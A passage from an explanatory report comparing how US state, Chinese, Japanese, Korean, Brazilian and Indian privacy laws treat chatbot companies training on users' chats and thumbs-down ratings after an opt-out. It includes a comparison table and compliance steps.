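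Dana would have a better argument under the law's limits on how businesses use personal information. A business may use the information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose it was collected for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. The test depends partly on what people would reasonably expect, and a use that fails it requires consent. Someone who has turned training off would hardly expect a thumbs-down to turn it back on for the whole conversation. California has not settled whether a notice on a help page would change that.

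People can also limit how a business uses sensitive information, such as details about their health. The limit has exceptions for improving the company's own service and for uses that don't involve drawing conclusions about the person. Training a chatbot probably fits at least one of these exceptions, so the limit may not protect information about Dana's transplant.

De-identified data is exempt from these rules if the business meets three conditions:

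- It takes reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can link the data to a person.
- It publicly commits to keeping the data de-identified and not trying to reverse this.
- It binds anyone who receives the data to the same terms by contract.

Data passes the underlying test if no one could reasonably use it to learn about a particular person. Dana's message would fail even without the name, but a noisy thumbs-up with no identifier would probably pass. The law doesn't mention differential privacy or set a value for ε.

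Since January 2025, the law has also recognized that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. A chatbot that could repeat Dana's message might therefore hold her personal information, even if the company had deleted the original chat. Adding noise during training would be useful evidence that the chatbot couldn't repeat the message.

### Stricter states and new chatbot laws

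Other states protect health information more strongly. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires opt-in consent to use health data for anything beyond providing what the person asked for, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. If Dana lived in Seattle, the company could answer the ibuprofen question without extra consent, but it would need opt-in consent to train on the mention of the transplant.

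Maryland goes further and lets a business use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary for a product or service that the person requested, even with the person's consent. The law has applied to companies' use of data since April 2026. Its definition of health data covers data that a business uses to identify someone's health status. A chatbot company could argue that Dana's chat falls outside this definition because the company uses it to improve answers, not to find out who has had a transplant.

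Connecticut has taken a milder approach. Since July 2026, companies covered by its privacy law have had to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

US state lawmakers have also been writing rules specifically for chatbots. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* follows 98 bills in 34 states and lists 16 enacted laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*, early laws in California and New York mainly required companies to disclose that users were talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, while the 2026 bills often add rules about data. Some would ban selling chat logs or using them in advertising. Limits on training are less common, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes some bills that would restrict training on minors' data.

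Oregon's and Washington's laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, take effect on January 1, 2027. Oregon's law lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), but its main requirements concern disclosure, suicide prevention and minors. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, in force since May 2025, prohibits companies from selling a user's health information without consent, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). That prohibition doesn't settle whether a company can itself train on the information.

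Some proposals deal with training directly. A model bill from the privacy group EPIC (2026) would require affirmative consent from adults and ban training on what minors type. The Arizona Legislature's bill *chatbot regulations; personal data; requirements* would prohibit providers from processing a minor's chat log without a parent's affirmative consent.

A July 2026 draft bill in the U.S. Congress would stop companies from charging users more, or giving them worse service, for refusing to let their chats be used for training. It would also limit storage of chat logs to five years in most cases, the same length of time Anthropic now keeps rated conversations.

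### Consent in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of Europe's "legitimate interests" legal basis, so a company that wants to train on personal data normally needs consent. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require chatbot providers to get consent for personal information in training data unless another law allows its use. Providers also must not collect unnecessary personal information or illegally keep inputs that could identify a user.

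The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, took effect in November 2025. Under it, a company that trains on what users type should have records of their authorization. The company must tell users prominently that it trains on their input and give them a convenient way to turn this off, for example within four clicks of the main screen. Sensitive personal information requires separate consent, meaning that the person agrees specifically to that use and not just to the general terms.

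The requirement for consent is somewhat at odds with the off switch, which implies that training can be on until the user objects. Companies have applied it that way. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' data by default and offer an opt-out. Companies presumably count acceptance of the terms as consent. The standard is formally voluntary, although it supports the registration of public AI services. The Georgetown University center that translated it thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

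The user's consent also doesn't cover other people mentioned in the chat. The standard requires the consent of each person whose information is in the training data. If Dana mentioned a colleague in rehab, the company would need the colleague's consent too. It would have little chance of getting it, so in practice it would have to remove references to the colleague from the text.

China's newest rules concern chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend. The first draft would have required separate consent to train on any conversation with such a chatbot, which Geopolitechs called "pretty burdensome" for developers. The final version requires separate consent only to train on sensitive personal information in the conversations, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction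 Services* (2026). Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported that the rules came into force on July 15, 2026.

If Dana talked to a virtual friend every evening about life after the transplant, the company would need separate consent to train on the medical details, but it could treat small talk about fencing under the ordinary consent rules. The new rules don't cover assistants that only answer questions or help with work, so they wouldn't apply if Dana asked one about ibuprofen. The general privacy law would still apply, and it also requires separate consent for health data. The new rules therefore mostly make explicit, for one kind of chatbot, that this requirement applies to training.

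They do give users the right to copy and delete their conversation history, and they bar providers from passing conversations to third parties without explicit consent unless the law provides otherwise. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use these services, and no minor may have a virtual partner or virtual family member.

The new rules set fines of at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even if a violation harms someone's life or health. But these fines apply only where no other law sets a penalty. The general privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue for a serious violation.

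Chinese law exempts anonymized data only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the anonymization. Removing the account name is not enough, and neither the law nor the standard gives a value of ε that would be sufficient.

### Japan, South Korea, Brazil and India

**Japan** has come closest to answering the question about ratings. In June 2023 its privacy regulator warned OpenAI about how it collected sensitive information. As part of that warning, the regulator told OpenAI not to handle sensitive information in prompts that users had chosen to keep out of training, unless it had a legitimate reason. The warning doesn't mention ratings, but a thumbs-down on a wrong answer seems a weak reason to train on Dana's medical history.

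Japanese companies generally don't need consent to use ordinary data for the purpose they announced. In January 2026, the regulator published a plan to relax the consent rules for data used only to produce statistics, a category meant to include some AI development. It also planned financial penalties and stronger protection for children under 16.

**South Korea**'s most relevant decision concerned ScatterLab, which made the chatbot Iruda. ScatterLab also ran apps that analyzed users' relationships from their uploaded private messages. It used about 9.4 billion of those messages, from 600,000 users, to develop and run Iruda, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Its privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but in April 2021 the regulator held that logging in under that policy was not consent to this use. The regulator fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about $92,000)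 for this and other violations. A company that trained on rated chats based on a sentence in a help page would face the same objection.

**Brazil** conditionally accepted training without consent. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' public posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The authority lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify people, simplify its objection form and leave out users under 18 for now. The opt-out was part of what made the training acceptable, so a company would have trouble justifying a rating button that overrides it. Training on private chats would also be harder to defend than training on public posts.

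**India**'s new privacy law relies mainly on consent. It also lets a company use data that someone gave it voluntarily for a stated purpose, unless the person has indicated that they don't consent. A thumbs-down might qualify, but someone who has switched training off has already indicated that they don't consent. Users under 18 need a parent's verifiable consent. The law's main duties begin in May 2027, under rules published in November 2025. Until then, rules from 2011 require consent to collect sensitive data such as medical histories.

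### The rules side by side

A dagger (†) marks a point that the law has not settled. The entries for India describe the new law.

| | Default for training | Sensitive data | Children | Thumbs-down after an opt-out | Effect of DP or de-identification | Highest usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Consent or legitimate interests | Usually explicit consent | Parent's consent below an age of 13 to 16, if the company relies on consent | Probably doesn't permit training † | Exempt if nobody can reasonably identify the user; no set ε | €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
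| US, federal | No general consent rule; companies must keep their promises | No general rule | Parent's consent under 13, and separately for disclosure to train AI | Possibly deceptive if the exception is hard to find † | No general rule † | Deletion of models; $53,088 per violation of the children's rule |
| California | Use must fit the purpose and users' expectations; opt-out covers sales | Right to limit use, probably not for training † | Opt-in to sales under 16 | Probably needs new consent † | Exempt if the business meets three conditions | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional or involving under-16s |
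| China | Consent; in practice, on with an opt-out † | Separate consent | Parent's consent under 14 | Probably doesn't permit training † | Exempt only if irreversible | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue |
| Japan | Announced purpose | Consent to collect | Parent's consent for young children; no age in the law † | Not for sensitive data without a good reason; ordinary data † | Coded data can serve new internal purposes | 100 million yen for defying an order |
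| South Korea | Consent, or a use closely related to the original purpose † | Separate consent | Parent's consent under 14 | Probably doesn't permit training † | Coded data can be used for research, perhaps including training † | Normally 3% of revenue |
| Brazil | Legitimate interests with an opt-out, or consent | Usually specific consent | Child's best interests; parent's consent under 12 † | Probably doesn't permit training † | Exempt unless someone could reverse it with reasonable effort | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais |
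| India | Consent, or data given voluntarily for a stated purpose | No separate category | Parent's consent under 18 | Probably doesn't permit training † | No rule on anonymization † | 500 million rupees, or 2 billion for children's data |

Every entry in the ratings column has a dagger. The entries are fairly consistent, but they are interpretations of general rules, and a court could decide differently if the company had clearly explained the exception when the user clicked.

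### Meeting the strictest rule

A developer could follow each country's rules separately, with training on by default for adults in most of the US and off in India. That would keep more data, but the company would have to know where each user lives and follow every change in the law. To use one system everywhere, it would have to take the strictest rule on each point:

1. Leave training off until the user agrees, and ask again before training on older chats under new terms.
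2. Make a rating count only as a rating. If the user has not agreed to training, ask in a separate box that shows which messages the company would use.
3. Exclude everyone under 18, or get a parent's verifiable consent. A child's chats would need a further consent before they went to an outside developer.
4. Remove details about other people.
5. Keep a record of what each user agreed to, make refusal as easy as agreement, and stop using a conversation when its user withdraws.
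6. Add noise to protect users, but still ask for consent to use the text.

Under most of these laws, the company could ask for a second, specific consent to train on sensitive details such as Dana's mention of the transplant. On a strict reading of Maryland's law, that consent wouldn't be enough, and the company would have to remove such details or discard the conversation. To do either, it would first need software that recognizes them, and the public version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no category for illnesses.

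Opt-in consent would also shrink a small supply of ratings. If users rate one reply in 1,000 and a fifth of them agree to training, ten million replies yield 2,000 usable ratings. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse, particularly in how often they discuss their health.
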